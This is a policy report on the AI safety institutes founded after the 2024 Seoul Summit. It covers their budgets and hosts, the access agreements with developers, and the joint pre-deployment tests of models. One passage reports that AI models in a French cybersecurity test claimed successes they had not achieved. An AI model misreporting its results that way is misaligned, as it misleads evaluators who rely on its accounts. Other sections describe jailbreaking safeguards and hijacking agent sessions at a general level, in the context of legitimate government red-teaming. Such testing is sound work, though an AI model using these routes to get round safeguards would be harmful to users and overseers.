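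Being open about a change does not stop a company from making it. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper updated for a June 2026 conference, report that Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited the collective action problem: one company gains little safety by stopping if its rivals carry on. That is a serious argument, but the Seoul commitments were supposed to help with this problem by having rivals make the same promise at the same time. They could help only if each company believed that the others would keep the promise.

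No institute is responsible for checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and outsiders often cannot tell. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* therefore proposes independent reviewers. When it appeared, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. The frameworks have had more effect as a model for legislation, and the EU and California now refer to them in binding rules.

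### Why governments chose this form

The signatories did not publish a joint explanation for avoiding binding terms, but their situation and their own words suggest several reasons.

Speed was one reason the summit produced voluntary agreements rather than a treaty. It took place only six months after Bletchley, and countries often need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. The science was also unsettled. In *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, NIST listed a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems its institute had to solve. A treaty on testing written that May would have had to leave the methods open or require ones that the testers themselves thought immature. Some participants made a similar case for the company commitments, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of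 Toronto, who praised their "flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves".

National laws were a further obstacle. The EU was about to regulate general-purpose models, while British ministers had told MPs not to expect an AI bill. A duty to share test results with other institutes, or to act on them, would have meant something different for a regulator than for a body that depends on developers' goodwill. The signatories therefore promised to align their policies only "where appropriate" and "in line with our governance frameworks". Governments could sign without changing their laws, so signing gave the institutes no new powers.

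The form also made it easy for the United States to take part. Most frontier developers are based there, so a network without it would have had little to test. A formal treaty would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Because the American institute had no statute of its own, the administration could commit it to international cooperation by its own decision, and a later administration could drop the plan just as easily. On the day the summit opened, Raimondo announced that the Commerce Department planned to work with a global network and to bring the institutes together near San Francisco later that year.

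## The national institutes set up after Seoul

When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, Canada had launched its institute nine days earlier and several other members had none. South Korea opened its own six days after the meeting. France had public bodies that could do the work but had not yet named an institute. Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would ever found one, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The Network's mission statement described its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so a country could join before deciding what to build.

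South Korea, Canada and Australia each set up a new office inside an existing ministry or research body. France put four existing agencies under common direction. India planned a hub that would work through universities and other partners.

### South Korea

The South Korean government announced its plan for an AI safety institute during the Seoul Summit. Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* lists two aims for the institute, helping the country lead the global AI race and limiting the technology's harms. Officials were then still discussing how to secure a budget. On 22 May, after the ministers' session, Science Minister Lee Jong-ho said that the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research organisation, would host the institute (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*).

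By October, South Korean officials had visited the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, and had decided the new institute's functions with help from advisory committees. It was to have separate divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the government planned to start with ten people from ETRI and some staff on loan from elsewhere, then recruit about twenty more after 2025.

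South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, with Kim Myung-joo as its first director. It started with eight people from the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports concern that this was too few for both international work and thorough safety work at home. The institute planned to have 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. Early estimates of its budget ranged from 10 to 20 billion won a year (roughly $7 million to $15 million).

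The Korea AI Safety Institute's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, lists the institute's tasks as leading on AI safety policy, running experiments, bringing the latest safety technology to Korea, and researching new risks. Kim emphasized industry more. He said that the institute was not a regulatory agency and would share solutions with companies so that safety regulations did not hinder them, including when they expanded abroad. South Korean AI developers such as Naver and Samsung may have to meet foreign rules, and an institute that knows how other countries test models can help them do so. This is a different service from warning a government about dangerous models.

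ETRI's record in testing is easier to see than the institute's. In November 2025 ETRI announced an international standard on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, whose development it had led. The standard covers tests throughout a system's life, including tests of data quality, performance and bias. ETRI called it the first key international AI testing standard that South Korea had led. ETRI did not credit the safety institute with the standard, so it is better evidence of the expertise available to the institute than of the institute's own work.

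South Korea is also unusual because its institute is written into law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the act took effect in January 2026. The OECD lists an AI safety institute among the bodies the act provides for.

### Canada

Canada's government promised C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, the month before the Seoul Summit. CSIS noted that autumn that the government had not said how many years the money would cover. The money turned out to cover five years, or about C$10 million a year. According to CSIS's sources, UK AISI had about £50 million a year at the time, roughly nine times as much.

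The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal ministry for industry and research. Ministers needed no new law because they were adding an office to an existing department. The institute shares the research with two other organisations. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds and connects academics, runs a programme for outside researchers, and the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, works on projects the government chooses.

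This arrangement suits a country with strong university researchers in AI and few frontier developers. Academics can study how to make models safer without seeing an unreleased one. The arrangement is less suited to testing a new model in the two weeks before its launch, because that requires an institute with its own staff, ready-made tests and a cooperative developer.

The Canadian institute is abbreviated CAISI, as was the American institute under its previous name, so "CAISI" in a document from 2025 or 2026 may refer to either.

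### France

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. It has no legal personality, as the head of the AI programme at Inria, the national computer science institute, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). The government created no new organisation. INESIA is a common strategy and a common name for researchers and engineers who work for four existing bodies:

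- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a centre of expertise on digital regulation at the economy ministry

Two other parts of government steer the work: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which is responsible for business policy.

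This design has the advantage of experience. LNE (2025) reported in February 2025 that it had evaluated AI for more than 15 years and carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language and image processing systems and of robots. Inria had been working since 2020 on tools that reveal how the algorithms of large platforms such as Amazon and Booking.com set prices and rank offers. Few of these systems were frontier models, but the teams already knew how to design a test and defend its results, whereas a new office would have had to recruit people with those skills.

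The design also has drawbacks. INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot normally sign a contract or employ anyone in its own name. If a developer offered early access to a model, one of the four members or the French state would presumably have to make the agreement. The members, which have their own managers and budgets, must also agree on priorities, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of their work exists because of INESIA.

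INESIA also has no published budget of its own, though it has support from France 2030, a national investment plan. In September 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems under France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme covers much the same subject as INESIA's work, but its funding is not part of INESIA's budget.

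INESIA's stated missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, to make advanced models secure, and to support regulation. Inria's programme director described the support for regulation as a major difference from other institutes. INESIA was to produce measures and test methods for the whole range of systems that the EU's AI Act regulates, well beyond frontier models. It would cover requirements such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency, and help the regulator apply them. One early project was a public ranking of language models by their performance in French, partly on questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

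By the end of 2026, national security was more prominent in INESIA's work. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, an account of a public event on 7 December, describes work on cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the manipulation of information. The work is all meant to help the state respond to national security risks from AI, though it also supports the AI Act. ANSSI is a cybersecurity agency and would naturally stress security, so its account may exaggerate the change. Still, these subjects are much closer to UK AISI's than INESIA's plans of early 2025 were.

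The same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on AI and cybersecurity. The tests involved flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), a forged signature, and a replica of a road tunnel in which AI models took control of the fans. According to *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026), the models impressed the testers about as often as they stumbled, and they reported successes they had not achieved. An evaluator who relies on a model's own account of an attack may therefore overrate the result. In the tunnel test, evaluators can check the result directly by seeing whether the fans respond.

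INESIA's plans for 2027 include better evaluation methods, French expertise in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and closer technical work with the other institutes.

### India

India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, a day before the French launch. His ministry had consulted on the idea in October 2024 with companies including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, as well as the Indian Institutes of Technology and civil society groups. The consultation moved the plan away from regulation and towards setting standards, identifying risks and detecting harm.

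India's institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. The mission had set aside 200 million rupees (about $2.3 million) for "safe and trusted" AI, and officials expected to draw on this for the institute's first budget. Even if the institute received all of it, its budget would be among the smallest known for such a body.

The Indian government chose what it calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central hub coordinates projects carried out by its partners. These include universities, technology companies and international organisations such as UNESCO. The institute is to base its research on Indian data and on the country's social and linguistic diversity. This could fill a gap, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and institutes in London or Washington have less reason to check how a model behaves in Telugu or Marathi.

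Such a hub is cheap and can grow by adding partners. It is probably a poor fit for confidential testing, because a developer worried about leaks would rather give an unreleased model to one secure team than to a group of universities. Some of the partners are also technology companies, so the hub would have to keep them out of evaluations of their own or their rivals' products.

India was not a founding member of the Network, having signed only the ministers' statement in Seoul.

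### Australia

Australia signed the Statement of Intent in May 2024 and helped launch the Network that November, but its government did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025. In the year between, officials represented Australia in the Network without an institute.

The Australian AI Safety Institute is an office in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, and the government planned for it to begin work in early 2026. Its main tasks are to monitor and test new AI systems and share what it learns about their risks. Existing regulators still enforce the law. The general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI.

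### Kenya, Germany and Italy

Kenya is a member of the Network but has no known institute. It was not one of the Seoul signatories, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed it as the last founding member. In February 2025, LNE listed Kenya among the countries with AI safety institutes. LNE seems to have confused membership with having an institute, since the Kenyan government had not announced one.

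As the only African member, Kenya can contribute knowledge that the others lack. The Network's joint testing exercises in 2025 covered Kiswahili, for example. CSIS suggested that newer members such as Kenya and Australia could do more specialised work while the larger institutes took on more of the general work. It also suggested that developing countries might notice risks that the existing members and their companies had missed. Testers who speak a language well can tell, without a large laboratory, whether a model has refused a dangerous request or only misunderstood it.

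Germany and Italy, by contrast, signed the Statement of Intent, and CSIS counted them as potential members when the plan for a network first appeared, but neither joined at the launch or had founded an institute by then. A December 2024 review of France's AI strategy, published by ActuIA (2024), called France the only EU member state in the Network "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute". France was the only EU member state in the Network, but its institute, INESIA, did not yet exist.

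Germany's lack of an institute is unlikely to be due to a lack of expertise. Its Federal Office for Information Security does work similar to ANSSI's, so the government could have built something like INESIA from what it already had. EU membership may have made a national institute less urgent, since the European Commission has its own place in the Network and the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all member states. However, France is also a member and still set up its own institute.

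### China's counterpart

China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its public debut around the Paris summit in February 2025. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them in discussions with foreign institutes. It resembles INESIA more than UK AISI in this respect. Two parts of the French government direct INESIA, but how far the Chinese government directs the association is less clear.

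The Chinese association is outside the Network partly because it appeared about three months after the Network launched, and because the Network grew out of a text that China had no chance to sign.

Politics is probably the larger obstacle. CSIS recommended opening the Network to more countries, perhaps on condition that they could show enough expertise to contribute. Its paper warned that even countries with similar values might make cooperation harder if they lacked expertise. China would easily meet the condition on expertise, but it is a strategic rival of the United States, the member on which the others most depend. The same paper also presented the Network as a way to extend American leadership in AI governance. Institutes that test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or weapons would also be reluctant to share detailed results with a rival state.

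### The institutes compared

The table shows the institutes as of December 2026. Many governments have not updated their budget figures, so each budget is listed with the year it applied to.

| Institute | Founded | Host | Founding instrument | Budget | Statutory basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology at founding; now the Cabinet Office, according to the institute | Ministers' decision | About £50 million a year (2024) | No |
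| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Announced November 2023 | NIST | Commerce Department decision, supporting an executive order | $10 million (2024) | No |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Not found | None at founding |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision | €46.5 million for setup (2024) | Yes, the AI Act |
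| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024, in a centre from 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$10 million a year (2024) | No |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Ministers' decision | C$50 million over five years (2024) | No |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | ETRI | Science ministry decision | 10–20 billion won a year, tentative (2024) | Yes, the AI Basic Act, since January 2026 |
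| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Minister's announcement | Up to 20 crore rupees at first (2024) | No |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | None of its own; two government bodies steer it | Government decision | Not found | No |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government announcement | A$29.9 million over four years (2025) | No |

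In late 2024, CSIS found that most members' annual budgets were around $10 million and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. The Canadian and Australian budgets are somewhat below that level, and India's is far below it. Britain's institute is much larger than the others. An institute with 30 people can follow research, adapt other institutes' tests and examine a few models closely, but it could not evaluate every major release across several kinds of risk. Most of these countries therefore need to use other institutes' results.

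CSIS also found that most members planned to do research, build tests, evaluate systems and publish guidance, while only the EU planned to investigate breaches of its rules. Their hosts varied more, and the type of host probably affects what an institute does well. A standards agency such as NIST knows how to get companies to agree on a method, whereas a research organisation such as ETRI is better placed to invent one. An office inside a ministry has the easiest access to the officials who might act on its findings.

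### Did the Seoul Summit cause them?

The Seoul Statement of Intent did not commit governments to creating these institutes. The dates only partly fit the common account that governments agreed in Seoul to create them and then did so.

Canada is the clearest exception, because its government had promised the institute and its funding the month before the Seoul summit. The summit may have influenced how the institute would work with others, but it cannot explain Canada's decision to found one.

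The evidence that the summit led to a new institute is much stronger for South Korea. The government announced its institute at the summit, The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) called it a follow-up to the summit, and the institute links its tasks to the Seoul Declaration. The signed texts were not the cause, though, since the plan was ready when the leaders met. More likely, the government wanted something to announce as host and followed the example of the British, American and Japanese institutes.

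In France, the work began before the Seoul summit. Inria and LNE announced an agreement to set up a joint evaluation centre the day after the summit ended, on 23 May 2024, so they must have negotiated it beforehand. Inria's programme director said in early 2025 that the partners had been cooperating on evaluation for over a year. LNE's *AI* (2024) linked the agreement to the coming EU rules and to France's international initiatives. In late 2024, CSIS guessed that France might name an official institute at the Paris summit, much as South Korea had at Seoul. The French government named one ten days before the Paris summit's main sessions.

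India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, made its announcement in the same week. Britain and the United States had similarly timed their institutes to Bletchley. Governments seem to have used the next summit as a deadline for plans they already had, so the summit series as a whole explains the timing better than Seoul does.

Six of the ten countries that signed the Statement of Intent had no institute when the summit ended. South Korea, Canada, France and Australia later set one up, while Germany and Italy had not done so when the Network launched. India, which had not signed, also founded one. Signing did not necessarily cause the four signatories to found institutes, since governments already interested in AI safety were more likely to do both.

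Seoul's influence is easier to see in the role the new institutes took on. Inria described INESIA as France's contribution to the network of institutes, an idea that leaders had endorsed in Seoul. Australia may be the best example of a country that founded an institute because it was already a member of the Network. It had no institute when it signed in Seoul or when the Network launched, and by November 2025 it had spent a year in a group whose other members mostly had their own technical staff. The Australian government has not given this as its reason, and domestic concern about AI could explain the decision equally well.

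## How companies came to give institutes access to their models, 2024 to 2025

The British and American institutes, whose results the smaller institutes depended on, needed the companies' consent to test unreleased models. At Bletchley the companies had made only general promises. On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced more specific commitments in separate access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Access agreements are voluntary arrangements in which a developer lets an institute test its models under agreed terms.

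### What the agreements cover

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The companies and the institute would also research evaluation methods together, and the institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

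OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntary agreements with UK AISI too. The fullest public account of how British access works is UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. The institute picks models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. Because time is short once a model arrives, its researchers design, review and approve the tests beforehand, and even draft the report. They then work through up to three tiers of testing, moving to the next one if the results are surprising or worrying:

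- Light testing is automated. It takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard testing adds manual work, such as developing new attacks on the safeguards, and takes one to two weeks.
- Elevated testing includes full red-teaming by experts and sometimes human uplift studies. It can take several weeks.

UK AISI described this as an ideal it was working towards. It also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model to gain time, but nobody had settled how similar the two models would have to be.

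Developers and institutes both have secrets to protect. Developers worry about leaks, so UK AISI limits information about a test to named lists of staff and uses code names for each main company and each pre-release exercise. Developers first promised the Taskforce that they would not log its tests, and the institute still asks this of them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting testers' privacy as well as developers', a need often overlooked in discussions of access.

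The developer sees the findings first, normally before release. The British and American institutes have shared results with each other, and other agencies may see them too, but the public sees only a selection. The developer may not see everything either, because in October 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that touched on national security.

Neither NIST's announcement nor UK AISI's account describes a procedure for resolving disagreements, so the release decision stays with the developer, and either side can presumably end the arrangement. NIST also did not say what counts as a "major" model, how many days of access an institute gets, or whether a company must respond to findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Outsiders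 therefore cannot tell whether a company has kept its agreement unless the company or the institute tells them.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes tested two unreleased models together in late 2024. These were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes gave each developer their findings before release. They published the findings four weeks after the Sonnet release and 13 days after the o1 release, so early customers had to decide whether to use the models before the findings were public.

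NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The evaluation of o1 covered the first three. The two institutes ran their own tests and discussed methods and results with each other.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, the model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the hacking tasks, the model had to find a string of text hidden in a target system. Each model got ten attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. This is a fair way to score hacking because an attacker needs only one success and can usually tell when an attack has worked.

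UK AISI used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which were private, partly to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. Experts rated each challenge's difficulty by skill level, such as "technical non-expert", which might be a software engineer who knows little about security, or "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional security experience. When Sonnet failed a task, testers sometimes gave it hints to find out how much human help it needed.

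The institutes also ran the tests on models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The o1 figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and the full technical report.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
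| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

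Neither model was a large step up from those already available. o1 had its clearest lead in the American hacking test, where it solved every challenge that any other model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. Many of the other gaps were tiny. For example, the Sonnet test had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% means five tasks solved against four.

The scores also depended on the set-up. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the apprentice tasks in its own test, but 46% when UK AISI used it as a comparison for o1, with 13 tasks instead of 14. On the American test of improving machine learning models, it apparently fell from 57% to 49% or less. Since the model was the same, the tests or the software around them had probably changed. The full o1 report also gives two figures for o1's apprentice score, 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed results. The scores are reliable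 as rough levels, but not for ranking models that differ by a few points.

The American institute tested biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did worse than human experts in most categories, but slightly better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. The questions did not cover biological weapons, and UK AISI published none of its biology findings for either model, so the public learned very little about the risk that most needed government testing.

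The results on Sonnet's safeguards were much clearer. Most of the public jailbreaks that the American institute tried worked, and UK AISI found that it could routinely bypass the safeguards using a mix of public and private jailbreaks. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

In their full report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that the testing period was short and that users would probably find better techniques later. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user with a larger budget might get better results from the model.

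o1 was harder to judge because the institutes had an early version that struggled to use tools and format its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors. In the report on that test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted that o1 kept solving more challenges as its attempts went on, when the other models had mostly stopped improving. Attempts in the American hacking test ended after 100 messages, so a higher limit might have raised its score. UK AISI concluded that it could not say how capable o1 was at its best.

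The scores were soon out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

### Why testers ask for models without safeguards

UK AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests, along with the version meant for the public. If a tester asks the public version how to make something dangerous and it refuses, the tester learns about its safeguards but not whether it could have given a useful answer. A user who later finds a jailbreak will get whatever answer the model can give. With both versions, UK AISI can measure what the model is able to do and, separately, how hard the safeguards are to break. Testers with only a few days of access also save time because they do not have to find jailbreaks before they can start.

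By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both provided such versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. Anthropic also gave testers documents on how its safeguards worked and live scores from its classifiers, the separate programs that look for harmful content. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

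That is much more than a customer gets, but it is still limited. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send queries and read the output. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, they see all of its internal workings and can train the model further. Access to a helpful-only model alone still counts as black-box. UK AISI had also asked in 2024 to train models further, but neither company listed this among the things it had provided.

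Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, and that leaked details of a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers. Grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design, which competitors would like to know. They argue that companies can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and systems that let testers run deeper analyses without holding a copy of the model.

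### What developers changed

The most detailed examples come from work that lasted months. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, fixing how it enforced its rules, and retraining some classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked across the whole system required sophisticated methods, and an attacker trying to develop one would set off many warnings and probably lose their account.

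The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. By combining them with an attack on the AI model, the institute could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Anthropic had both institutes test several versions of its classifiers, before and after it released models such as Claude Opus 4. It patched some weaknesses one at a time. After one especially broad jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

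These are mainly the companies' own accounts, and the companies had an incentive to choose flattering examples, but the institutes did endorse these accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of safeguards, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes the improvements to the American institute's research. The testing probably made these products harder to misuse. Neither company described a case in which an institute's finding delayed or stopped a release, so the examples don't show what happens when a fix would be expensive.

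### What each side gains

A developer that gives an institute access to its model gets skilled testers at little direct cost. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited governments' national security expertise as a reason for working with them. The developer can also tell customers and politicians that an independent body has examined its model.

Politics probably mattered as well. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that California's legislature was about to vote, possibly that same week, on a bill to regulate AI broadly. SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed his company's agreement and wrote that "we think it's important that this happens at the national level". A company facing a state law had an interest in showing that a voluntary federal arrangement could work. This does not show that either company signed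 for that reason, and both were still expanding the work a year later.

The institute learns about upcoming models early and has a chance to get problems fixed before the public can use them. It also learns how to test, since its staff see safeguards and internal results that outside researchers do not. But it comes to depend on the companies. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that the institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

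Giving an institute access to a model takes up a company's staff time and risks leaks and delays. Companies can justify this most easily when testing leads to a better product, such as one with a stronger classifier. They gain much less from a test that might show a model to be too dangerous to release. Voluntary access is therefore likely to work best for finding faults that a developer wants to fix anyway, and the 2025 examples fit that pattern.

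### Where access fell short in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports its safety tests. The model was arguably the most capable available at the time. According to PauseAI, a campaign group, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", although anyone could use the model for free. In April, Fortune (2025) asked Google whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Google's statement did not address the question, even though the company had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

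Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. More detail followed on 28 April. In July an MP or peer asked the British government whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in discussions with all major developers.

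In an open letter published by PauseAI on 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking those commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by UK AISI and others. But the company also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after releasing it in March.

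The lawmakers had a stronger case about transparency than about access. At Seoul, companies promised to explain how governments take part in assessing their models, which Google had declined to do when Fortune asked. The companies did not promise to give any government a model before release. The Bletchley statement came closer to requiring this through its principle of testing before and after deployment, but it set no rule for any particular model.

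A developer can also give access before release but leave too little time for testing. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The institute estimates that even its lightest tier of testing takes one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results. In less than a week it could run automated tests, but would have had to rush the checking or leave out the slower work by experts. Anthropic was among the most cooperative developers, so the short access probably had more to do with release schedules than reluctance.

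The American institute announced agreements with only two companies in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not follow until May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was in neither announcement. A company without an agreement could still offer a model for testing, as Google had in Britain, but it had made no general promise to the American institute to do so.

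An agreement with an institute does not always include access to models. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes it as an agreement to exchange information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models, and does not mention testing unreleased ones. This is consistent with the institute's earlier plan to use others' results.

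Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement, and in some ways these models are easier to test thoroughly. Institutes can study the model's internal workings, train it further and take as long as they like. Developers of closed models have been reluctant to give this kind of white-box access. But institutes usually start testing open-weight models only after release, and they don't get the developer's own test results or information about the training data unless the developer shares them.

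## The international network of institutes, 2024 to 2026

Officials from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after their leaders had proposed it at the Seoul Summit. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten still belonged to it in July 2026, though by then they had changed its name and leadership.

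### A forum with few rules

The founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), is about a page long. The members called the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and chose four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common best practices for testing, possibly with joint exercises and shared results from members' own evaluations
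- guidance, such as shared ways of interpreting tests
- inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development

They qualified each of the four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member that shares nothing does not break the agreement.

The mission statement is not a treaty and sets up no secretariat, common budget or voting procedure. It gives the Network no power over its members. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), delegates at the launch pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, not for running the Network.

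Before the launch, CSIS had urged the members to agree on specific goals, deliverables and deadlines. Cooperation takes staff time, and many other bodies, from the G7 to the International Organization for Standardization, wanted help from the same few experts. The members agreed only on the four broad priorities. Two or three institutes have led each joint testing exercise, and the members meet alongside a summit or a large machine learning conference, which probably saves them some travel.

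The first chair was Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute. She resigned after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and the post stayed empty until July, when the members elected Oliver Ilott, the director of UK AISI, to start in November (Goo (2025), in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*). Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, raised doubts about the American and British governments' plans a week after the launch. The institutes still carried out two joint testing exercises while the Network had no chair or was about to lose one, so their technical work does not seem to depend much on the post.

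### Three joint testing exercises

The Network has published the results of three joint testing exercises.

| | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Led by | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
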